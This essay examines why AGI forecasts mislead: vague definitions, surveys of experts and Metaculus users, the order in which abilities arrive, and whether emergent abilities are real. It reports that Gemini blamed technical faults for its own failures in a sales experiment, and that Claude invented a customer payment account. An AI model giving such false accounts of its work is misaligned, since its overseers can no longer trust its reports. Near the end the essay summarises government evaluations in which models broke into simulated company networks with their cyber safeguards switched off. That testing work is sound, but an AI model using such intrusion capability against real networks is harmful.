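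No new era began, and that October even the best AI agent failed at nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The Turing test's reputation did change, though. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a New Year's letter from DeepLearning.AI, dismisses the traditional version as unable to detect AGI reliably and proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" based on useful work. The new test would keep the original's strength, a judge who is free to try anything. Most benchmarks, by contrast, have a fixed set of questions, and developers end up tuning their models to those questions, at least indirectly.

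A five-minute chat tests only a small sample of what people can do. It seemed to test more because people who can converse fluently usually have many other abilities too. Asking for further tests after a machine passes this one is sometimes unfairly changing the standard, but not always.

Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, written in late 2024, explains why impressive feats are a biased sample of AI's abilities. Researchers mostly test AI on the tasks that are easiest to train it on, which have clear right answers and need little outside context. The article imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win every event, until someone notices that it has never entered one with an opponent, a teammate or physical contact. Similarly, nobody was testing AI systems on managing a class of third-graders.

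This is a good argument against concluding that the rest is near. Second Thoughts goes further and concludes that AGI is "not near at hand", which is harder to defend. The robot might be hopeless at tennis or might learn it in a week, and we don't know which because nobody has tried. One reader objected that several of the examples were about access, such as an AI that can't troubleshoot a struggling team without the team's emails, which someone could just hand over.

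Skeptics have also read too much into single failures. In spring 2025, some pointed to leading models' scores of under 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people. By early 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the best score to reach about 91% before 2027.

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of expecting two abilities to arrive far apart when they arrive close together. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says he gave AI a 7% chance of solving something like a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In mathematics the gap turned out to be narrow. So forecasting one date for several abilities isn't always wrong, and it may work quite well within a single field. Todd also expected no large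 effects on employment or GDP by now, and he was right about that.

### What experts said when asked for one date

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, experts gave very different answers to two nearly identical questions. Some gave dates for HLMI, which covers every task. Others gave dates for full automation of labor, which AI Impacts, the organization that runs the survey, defines as the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

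| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labor, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labor therefore can't come later than HLMI, but respondents forecast that it would come 69 years later.

Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's definition only concerns what machines could do, but some respondents may also have assumed that deployment was required. The preceding questions may also have contributed. Before asking about full automation, Grace and colleagues had respondents estimate when several particular occupations would be automated and think of one that would be among the last. Someone who has just pictured a job that hard to automate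 is likely to give a late date. The question about "every task" gave no examples, so it was easier to read as asking about a general level of ability, or a stage. I don't think the survey can prove this happened, but it would help explain why the dates for full automation were later.

Smaller differences in wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone will have a given probability of being reached, and others for the probability that it will be reached by a given year. Both questions describe the same probability curve, but according to Sarma and colleagues such framing effects can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. The HLMI forecast moved about as much between 2022 and 2023, by 13 years. That change is still informative because AI Impacts kept the questions mostly identical, but the date itself, 2047, deserves much less trust.

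These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts has since published the results of a December 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describing advanced AI in the headline as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The panel that Forecasting Research surveyed in April and May 2026 is more recent. Its median expert date for AGI, 2050, came with a wide range: a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, said 2047. All of these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 at all, which both groups thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' even-odds date would be somewhere in the late 2050s. (Half of all the probability is 62.5% of the 80%, and the panel's figures put that point between 2050 and 2065.)

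The same experts gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. So they evidently expect a strong AI programmer about twenty years before a complete replacement for office workers.

An earlier round of that panel shows how awkward it can be to score a bundle of abilities. The researchers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, each with its own set of abilities, and asked members what share of the panel would eventually pick each one as the closest match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. That number is a predicted share of the panel, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented it as a 23% chance of rapid progress until readers objected and the researchers corrected it. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of members would choose "rapid", the chance of that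 scenario being the most common choice would be zero.

People then compare forecasts like these as if they were about one event. Lee sets side by side three forecasts from 2026 that could all be correct. The State of AI Report gives 2027 for AGI, which it doesn't define. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives 2028 for AI that can take over coding at an AI company. Forecasting Research's experts give 2050 for AI that beats top professionals in every office job.

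In the July interview, Ord listed 14 errors about AI timelines. One is "forecasting very different things while using the same words", and another is assuming that capabilities arrive together. Related errors include believing that the current benchmark is the last one, conflating intelligence with capability, and trusting how impressive a model looks. Ord also listed mistakes about AI research, such as thinking it is just programming, and about using forecasts, such as ignoring the error bars or treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

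Ord gives a wide range for the arrival of transformative AI, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred and a median of 2038. But his target combines two conditions: the systems could take over the world if they wanted to, and they have doubled the speed of scientific progress. He chose this target to mark the deadline for making AI safe. If systems could take over the world well before they had doubled the speed of scientific progress, the real deadline would be earlier than his date.

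### The AGI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids vague definitions by listing specific tests. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets four tests, and a single system must pass them all and be able to explain what it is doing. In posts reported in Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Ethan Mollick reviewed which models had passed.

| Test | What the system must do | Model that Mollick credits |
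|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the sort used for the Loebner Prize, an old chatbot contest | GPT-4.5 |
| Common sense | Get 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun | GPT-3 |
| Mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's math section, working from images | GPT-4 |
| Video game | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None by March 2026 |

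Crediting GPT-3 is generous, since OpenAI reported that it scored only about 78% on a harder set of these sentences, but later models have made that objection irrelevant. The remaining test is a 1984 Atari game.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for AI because the player has to do many things in the right order before scoring any points. Specialized programs beat it years ago, but they practiced for far longer than 100 hours and couldn't have taken the SAT. A general model might well manage it if a lab made a serious attempt, but I suspect that few people at the labs care. The question can't resolve until somebody builds such a system, tests it and announces the result, so Metaculus users are partly forecasting whether anyone will try.

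The forecasts have moved erratically as a result. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes a median that fell from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042, and then, about a year later, to January 2026. The median had slipped back to October 2027 by October 2025, and to April 2028 by early 2026. Anyone who took the median as a summary of AI progress would have concluded that AI was stalling during the period when its mathematical ability rose fastest.

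Forecasts on a narrower question suggest that the game isn't the only reason forecasters chose a later date for weakly general AI. In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had a median of April 2026 for an AI that learns the game in under 30 minutes. That limit is much stricter than the 100 hours allowed for weakly general AI, yet the date was about a year and a half earlier. Perhaps forecasters allowed extra time for combining all the abilities in one system and having someone test it. Or perhaps the 62 people who answered the narrower question were more optimistic than the 1,700 who answered the broader one.

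*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) sets a harder combination of tests. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify it as an AI, answer exam questions across many subjects, solve programming interview problems, and assemble a detailed model car from a kit. The median forecast among Metaculus users was April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 that October, with the middle half of the probability running from late 2028 to 2045. The model car makes the question partly about robotics, so an AI could do nearly all office work and still fail because it can't assemble the car. An AI that passed every test might also still be bad at finishing a long freelance project.

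On a third question, Metaculus users in October 2025 expected superintelligence 32.8 months after weakly general AI, a milestone that formally requires a chatbot to finish an Atari game. Counting from their date for weakly general AI gives July 2030, almost three years before they expected the first *general* AI. The three names sound like successive stages, but the forecasts put the last stage before the middle one. This isn't quite a contradiction, because medians from different groups of people don't add up exactly.

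### Forecasting the last ability on purpose

Nothing above makes HLMI incoherent. It has a perfectly good date, the latest of all the arrival dates:

$$T_{\text{all}} = \max(t_1, \dots, t_n).$$

In the three-task example, this is year 11. It's the right date for someone who wants to know when people will no longer be needed for anything, and forecasters can put probabilities on it as long as they remember that it's the date for the slowest task. The same goes for any capability floor, meaning a level that all of a system's relevant abilities meet or exceed.

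Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, forecasts a floor of this kind. He uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. According to Digg, on November 25, 2026, he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. He is much more bullish than Forecasting Research's panel, but his bar is also much lower, because matching a typical person is easier than beating the top tenth of professionals in every office job.

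If the floor consisted of five independent abilities, a 65% chance of reaching all of them in time would require a 92% chance for each. With twenty abilities, each would need a 98% chance. So Legg must think either that the remaining weaknesses are strongly linked, so that fixing one tends to fix others, or that nearly all of them are about to disappear anyway. A strong link is plausible if most of the weaknesses share a cause, such as not being able to learn from experience.

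In practice, the problem with a floor is that its date depends so heavily on the last item. Without the third task, the date in the example moves from year 11 to year 5. Without the Atari game in Anthony's question, weakly general AI would have arrived in 2025, on Mollick's count. Forecasting Research's definition reduces this problem by requiring only 90% of the useful tasks in each occupation, so one unusual task can't delay the date. But it still requires every occupation, so a single profession that is hard for AI could delay the date by years.

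## Expecting abilities to arrive in a fixed order

Forecasters who give each ability its own date can still go wrong by taking the order of those dates for granted. People have based the order on observations such as that evolution produced reptiles before apes, that children learn to walk before they learn algebra, and that most adults can fold a shirt but can't prove a new theorem. Each of these suggests that AI should gain the earlier or more common abilities first.

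### Moravec's paradox and Moravec's robots

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known reason to distrust predictions that abilities will arrive in a fixed order in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. In 1979, his own robot cart had needed about five hours to cross a room full of chairs.

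Moravec's explanation was that seeing and moving had evolved over an enormously long time. People find these skills easy because the brain does the work unconsciously and very well. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". He suspected that it isn't especially difficult and only seems so because people are bad at it.

This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, implies that the order of difficulty for AI should be roughly the reverse of the order for humans. But about ten years later, in his book *Robot*, Moravec forecast four generations of general-purpose robots whose abilities would advance in the order that animals evolved them, starting with the simplest.

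| Generation | Comparable animal | Expected by | Main new ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 2010 | Moving around and handling objects in ordinary buildings |
| Second | Mouse | 2020 | Learning from reward and punishment |
| Third | Monkey | 2030 | Modeling the world and rehearsing actions mentally |
| Fourth | Human | 2040 | Abstract reasoning |

The first generation didn't arrive on time. In 2010 people could buy a robot vacuum cleaner, but not a machine that could also clear the table. The later abilities appeared without it. Programs without bodies learned Atari games from reward alone in the 2010s, and in 2026 an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, four years before the monkey-level robots were due.

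Moravec based his dates on computing power, but a shortage of it didn't hold the robots back. He thought a mouse-level robot would need about 100 billion instructions per second, which ordinary desktop processors could comfortably exceed by 2020.

Moravec's ladder was about robots. He expected reasoning programs to develop separately, and thought engineers would eventually combine them with third-generation robots to make the fourth generation. A theorem-proving program with no body is therefore consistent with his forecast, though not with the expectations of anyone who read "human, 2040" as the date when machines would reason well and expected a competent household robot long before that.

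According to the paradox, a skill that evolved early is likely to be hard to build, so AI should acquire it late, whereas according to the ladder AI should acquire it early. I think the paradox is the more reasonable inference, because every ancestor of a reasoning animal had to find food and avoid being eaten, but engineers can build a program that proves theorems without giving it those skills.

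The paradox isn't a reliable timetable either. Some old skills, such as Coey's example of recognizing faces, came years before mathematical research.

### Cats and schoolchildren

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on social media that AI would have to reach the level of a cat and a dog before it reached human level, and that it was nowhere near the animals' level. He thought a house cat had far more common sense and understanding of the world than any language model.

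LeCun later supported this with a calculation about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes per second, the child has taken in

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{7} \approx 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

through the eyes. A large language model of the time trained on about $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of text, some fifty times less. LeCun concluded that text alone was too thin a source for human-level intelligence.

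How well this claim has held up depends on what "human-level" means. If it means everything a person can do, it includes physical skills comparable to a cat's, so by definition those skills can't arrive after human-level AI. That doesn't help a forecaster predict when AI will prove theorems or write software. If the claim is that AI needs a cat's grasp of the physical world before it can do humanity's hardest intellectual work, the Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence against it. LeCun may still be right that language models lack something important, but it evidently wasn't necessary for mathematics.

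In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared AI models to children of different ages. His chart plots "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it. He labeled GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, and the line continues to an automated AI researcher or engineer. Because GPT-2 came out in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, he argued that another jump of the same size was plausible by about 2027 and would produce systems able to do AI research. He acknowledged that the comparison with children was highly imperfect.

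Toner calls this "my least favorite Y-axis of all time" and the clearest example of someone expecting uneven abilities to even out. She objects more to the labels than to the slope. The best models of late 2024 got about half the questions right on GPQA, a test of doctorate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a search engine. The same models had trouble telling whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Toner thought her three-year-old might already be able to do that, and probably would within a year. Such uneven abilities make it hard to match a model to a school year.

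Toner's other examples are summer jobs that a sensible teenager could do. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office, where it chose the stock, set prices and chatted with customers. Claude passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss, and invented an account for customers to pay into. It also told one customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie. In a separate experiment, Google's Gemini sold some merchandise online but blamed technical faults when it had failed to click buttons. Toner is impressed that either project worked at all. But someone who took "smart high schooler" literally would have expected AI to manage a shop before it could do doctorate-level science.

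The chart was more accurate about pace. In 2024 many people expected progress to level off, but Aschenbrenner expected it to continue at about the same rate. Models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, which fits his forecast better than a plateau. The chart's final label refers to 2027, so it isn't due yet.

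Toner thinks people who extrapolate to the end of a trend pay too little attention to what happens on the way. She would like them to study the order in which abilities arrive and the gaps between them, though she doesn't claim that AI will stay worse than people at anything forever. She compares AI progress to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. Anyone can predict that the temperature will eventually be the same everywhere, but until then there are swirls of very hot and very cold fluid, which matter a lot to whatever is inside them.

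### What researchers expected and what came first

Surveys of AI researchers provide a better test than any one person's ordering of abilities, because researchers forecast each task separately. The table compares forecasts for six tasks in the 2016 survey from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Each forecast is the year by which the pooled answers gave a 50% chance of success.

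| Task | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | Year met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee | 2022 | By about 2030 | Not clearly met |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | By 2028 | 2023 |
| Drive trucks for a living | 2027 | About 2035 | Not met |
| Write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | About 2030 | Not clearly met |
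| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | 2030–33 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove new theorems that top journals would publish | About 2060 | 2045 | 2026 |

The 2023 date for the novel comes from AI Impacts, and the one for theorems from the paper itself. The other four are estimates based on the order of the tasks in Grace and colleagues' chart, so they could be off by a year or two.

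Several entries in the last column are judgements:

- **Essays.** Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article by Scott Alexander, already treats this task as achieved. The essay also has to get past plagiarism detectors, which look for copied text. Detectors of AI writing are a different matter.
- **The Putnam.** In late 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's contest, in which the best human scored 90. It didn't have to work within the contest's time limit.
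- **Theorems.** AI systems have clearly proved results that top journals would want. The survey's wording also requires them to do so routinely and to come up with the theorems themselves, which is harder to confirm.
- **Laundry.** Robots have folded clothes in public demonstrations since 2024, but slowly. The survey only asks whether a leading lab could do it within a year if it tried, so a generous judge might pass them.
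- **The novel.** "Good enough" for the list isn't the same as being on it, and sales depend on a lot besides the writing.
- **Trucks.** Aurora, an American company, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025. A truck driver also has to cope with city streets, bad weather and loading docks. The survey asked about this one as an occupation, with the stricter requirement that machines do it better and more cheaply than people.

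Six tasks make 15 pairs. AI has achieved neither task in three of them, so the order is known for 12. The 2016 researchers got seven of those 12 the wrong way round, one more than guessing would on average. They wrongly expected laundry to come before essays, and laundry, trucks and the novel to come before both the Putnam and mathematical research.

The 2023 researchers got five of the 12 pairs wrong. Chatbots could already write a decent school essay when the survey went out, which helped the researchers get every pair that included the essay right. They got five of the other seven pairs wrong.

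These counts depend on the judgements about when each standard was met. If robots met the laundry standard in 2024, the errors fall to five out of 14 for the 2016 survey and three out of 14 for the 2023 survey. If AI doesn't yet meet the full standard for mathematical research, the errors fall to four out of nine and two out of nine. The six tasks also aren't a random sample of the 32 in the first survey or the 39 in the second, so the table can't show that researchers are worse than chance at ordering tasks in general.

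In six of the seven mistakes from 2016, the researchers put mathematics after something that more people can do, or that seems to need less intellect. They didn't treat all physical work as easy, since in 2023 they expected AI to take until 2040 to install the wiring in a new house. But they still expected AI to drive trucks ten years before it produced publishable theorems.

Their answers about which jobs will be automated last suggest the same belief. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the most common answers were computing and mathematics (91), science (77) and healthcare (56). Respondents could still be right, because an occupation includes more than its most impressive task. They also know their own work well, and people tend to notice more of the difficulties in jobs they do themselves.

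The researchers got the order right within mathematics, where contest problems came before research, but they greatly overestimated the gap. In 2016 they predicted about ten years between the Putnam and publishable theorems, and in 2023 they predicted at least twelve, but the actual gap was about a year.

The experts had also changed their minds about the order. In 2016 they expected truck driving more than twenty years before either the novel or the Putnam, and in 2023 they expected it after both. Grace and colleagues report that 15 of the 18 tasks they compared had moved later since 2016, but the novel, the Putnam and mathematical research all moved much earlier. Experts rearranged the sequence this much in seven years, so it isn't a good basis for a plan that requires the steps to come in order.

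Levermore (2023) assesses the 2016 survey more favorably, scoring its forecasts for individual tasks with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the task was met, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21, which Levermore considers fairly good. They would have done worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times further away (0.26) or 1.5 times closer (0.29), so as of that assessment they weren't clearly too optimistic or pessimistic overall.

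The score is weak evidence about order, though. By early 2023 it could only reflect that AI hadn't yet managed the Putnam or mathematical research, as the experts had predicted. Levermore warned that accuracy on near-term questions might not mean accuracy on long-term ones, and the largest errors did turn out to be on the tasks with the latest predicted dates.

### Driving automation

People also mistook the numbered levels of driving automation for a timetable. SAE International, an engineering standards organization, first published these levels in 2014, and Morris and colleagues later used them as a model for their levels of AGI.

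| Level | Who does the driving |
|---|---|
| 0 | The person, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking |
| 1 | The person, with help from the car in either steering or speed |
| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed, but the person must watch the road constantly |
| 3 | The car, under certain conditions, but the person must take over when it asks |
| 4 | The car, in limited areas or conditions, without needing a person to take over |
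| 5 | The car, anywhere a person could drive |

Many people expected the industry to pass through these levels in turn, and some carmakers planned accordingly. Audi announced a car with a level 3 system in 2017, but never switched it on for customers and gave it up in 2020. In October 2020 Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a level 4 taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area, with nobody in the driver's seat. Honda leased about a hundred level 3 cars in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling a level 3 system in Germany in 2022, at first for slow motorway traffic. By 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, while level 3 was still only an option on a few expensive cars.

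Level 3 turned out to be awkward because it relies on a person to take over. Someone who stopped driving twenty minutes ago has to understand the traffic and take control within seconds. When Google let employees try an early highway system, cameras caught some of them napping or putting on makeup, and the company decided to aim for cars that never needed to hand over control. A level 4 taxi can pull over and wait when it can't handle a situation. It also needs to work only in places its operator has chosen and mapped, so in one respect level 4 is easier than level 3.

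SAE's 2014 summary of its driving automation levels calls them descriptive and says they imply "no particular order of market introduction". The levels classify a system by how the car and the person divide the driving, not by how hard the system is to build. A level 4 shuttle on one quiet street may need much less skill than a level 2 car that people can use on any road.

### When the order can be predicted

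Some orders are safe to predict. If ability A is a component of ability B, then A can't arrive later:

$$t_A \le t_B.$$

A machine that can do a truck driver's whole job can drive on a highway, so highway driving will come first or at the same time. This inference holds only if both abilities have to meet the same standard. Even then, the gap between them could be a week or thirty years.

It's easy to mistake an ability that people have to learn first for one that the task itself requires. Children learn to count before they learn chemistry, but answering a chemistry question doesn't require counting the places where two lines cross. Hofstadter's forecast about chess rested on this mistake. Much of the disagreement with LeCun is also about whether reasoning requires an understanding of the physical world or whether every animal that reasons just happens to have one.

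Data and checkable rewards are a less certain guide, though they fit the table well. Contest problems and proofs have the checkable answers that Toner considers important, and essays had a huge supply of examples and a modest standard to meet. There are plenty of novels to learn from, but no quick way to test whether a new one is good. Robots that fold laundry lacked both a large stock of recorded movements and a cheap way to practice.

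But fitting this explanation to the order now is much easier than forecasting with it would have been in 2016, when few people expected a model trained on ordinary web text to become good at mathematics. The order also depends on the training method. If simulation makes it easy for robots to practice, or someone finds a reliable way to score fiction, AI could learn the remaining tasks in an order that today's explanation wouldn't predict.

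A good reward isn't enough by itself, either. In 2016 researchers expected AI to beat the best human players at new levels of *Angry Birds* within three years, the earliest date for any of the 32 tasks. The game gives an automatic score, and a computer can play it any number of times. But Asterisk counts the forecast as a clear miss by 2023. One likely reason is that the big labs had little interest in the game and put their effort into language models instead.

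## When gradual improvement looks sudden

Forecasters who get the order of abilities right can still misjudge how abruptly each one will arrive. The stage view implies sharp boundaries between stages, and test results often seem to support it because one model fails a task every time and the next one succeeds. Sometimes the underlying ability has jumped, but steady improvement produces the same pattern when a task is long and one mistake ruins it.

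Suppose a task has $L$ steps, a system gets each step right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of completing the whole task is

$$P = p^L.$$

A system with 90% reliability per step completes a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time, while one with 99% reliability completes it about 60% of the time. The table shows how the success rate changes if the error rate per step halves every year.

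| Year | Errors per step | Average steps right, out of 50 | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 10% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 48.8 | 28% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 49.4 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 49.7 | 73% |

Nothing special happens to the system in year 2 or year 3. But a tester who tried the whole task 20 times in year 1 would have about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, and might well report that the system couldn't do it. Marking each step would have shown that the system got 45 out of 50 right on average.

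The apparent boundary also moves with the length of the task. To have a 50% chance of success, a system needs about 93% reliability per step on a 10-step task and 98.6% on a 50-step task, so a steady improvement in reliability can look like a series of breakthroughs on longer and longer tasks.

Real mistakes aren't independent, and a good system can notice and fix some of them. If a system that gets each step right 90% of the time learns to fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 99% per step. Its success rate on the 50-step task then rises from 0.5% to 60%, even though it is no better at getting each step right the first time. If it learned to correct its mistakes over a short period, the jump would reflect a sudden improvement in its abilities.

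### The emergent-abilities dispute

AI researchers have mostly debated sudden jumps in terms of model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google's LaMDA models until they had 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

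The Word in Context test is another example of how flat performance can mislead experts. In this test, a model has to determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that major redesign.

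Wei and colleagues knew that scoring might explain part of the pattern. On six tasks, they found that among small models, the larger ones assigned more probability to the correct answer, even though test scores stayed flat. But they considered a lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because they also saw sharp gains on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a model to get a long answer exactly right.

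Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring probably explained most of the apparent suddenness. They used the $p^L$ formula above, with tokens (the chunks of text that models produce) in place of steps, and assumed that $p$ rises smoothly as models grow. To test this, they had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same answers in two ways. The first was accuracy, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, so an answer with one wrong digit scores no better than one with every digit wrong. By that measure, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when answers had four or five digits. The second was token edit distance, which counts how many tokens someone would have to change to correct the answer. By that measure, the models improved smoothly.

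Small samples made the jumps look sharper. When Schaeffer and colleagues added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on accuracy. They could also use only four models, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and nobody can tell from those two points whether an ability rose gradually between them.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there depended on two of its 39 preferred metrics, exact matching and multiple-choice grade. The second gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. If a slightly larger model raises the probability of the right answer to a two-option question from 45% to 55%, the grade goes from 0 to 1, but the Brier score only improves from about 0.30 to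 0.20. When the researchers switched to the Brier score, LaMDA's apparent jumps disappeared.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) describes an experiment that deliberately made gradual improvement look sudden. The researchers trained image classifiers that improved smoothly with size, then gave them credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. Scored this way, the classifiers seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

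Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that they weren't claiming language models can't have emergent abilities. A smooth curve found afterwards also isn't enough to predict when a model will pass an exam. A forecaster has to know how rising probabilities turn into correct answers, and Wei and colleagues had already found that they couldn't use their smoother measure to predict the model size at which a jump would come. The Brier score doesn't explain why a whole exam result would jump either, because an average over hundreds of questions jumps only if many of them flip from wrong to right at about the same model size.

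In 2024 Du and colleagues found sharp gains on some tasks even with continuous metrics. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they linked these gains to a threshold in pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They proposed calling an ability emergent if only models with lower loss have it. If they are right, some of the boundaries are real, and loss is a better guide to them than model size.

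Later work has added explanations but hasn't settled the dispute. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the view that larger models get predictably better at learning from examples in a prompt, and that further training makes them better at following instructions. Many seemingly separate abilities could then come from these two general ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it improves smoothly under a finer metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Some of this disagreement is about what "emergent" means. A smoother curve is good evidence against the claim that an ability was unpredictable, but not against the claim that small models couldn't do the task and large ones can.

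### A test that models either always or never passed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports results on the institute's hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

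| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that several of the conditions favored the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them login credentials. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. But AISI hadn't planted a way in, as it had in its earlier ranges, and the models had no internet access. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's own "Critical" cyber rating for both Astra models. It also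 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Partial progress on Zero Energy itself couldn't have given warning, because AISI had only just built it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Partial progress did give warning on an earlier range, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. A count of full completions would have stayed at zero until then. But Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already completed 16 steps on average, half the total, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview, though it never finished the range. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*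 (2026) also scores partial progress on this range, by grouping the steps into nine milestones.

The simple formula doesn't fit these numbers very well. If every step were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply about 95% reliability per step and one full success in every five runs. Opus 4.6 had no full successes in ten runs. By the same reasoning, Mythos Preview should have succeeded in nearly half its runs. Ten runs is a small sample, but a likely explanation is that some later steps are harder, in which case the average makes a model look closer to success than it is. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also cautions that step counts don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

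Other tests show that GPT-5.6 Sol could already do some of this kind of work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges based on real systems and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. That is a large improvement, but it looks much less like a boundary between stages than the Zero Energy result does.

Still, scoring alone probably can't explain Zero Energy. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate per step, the $p^L$ formula gives approximately

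$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{old}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{new}}} \approx \frac{\ln P_{\text{old}}}{\ln P_{\text{new}}},$$

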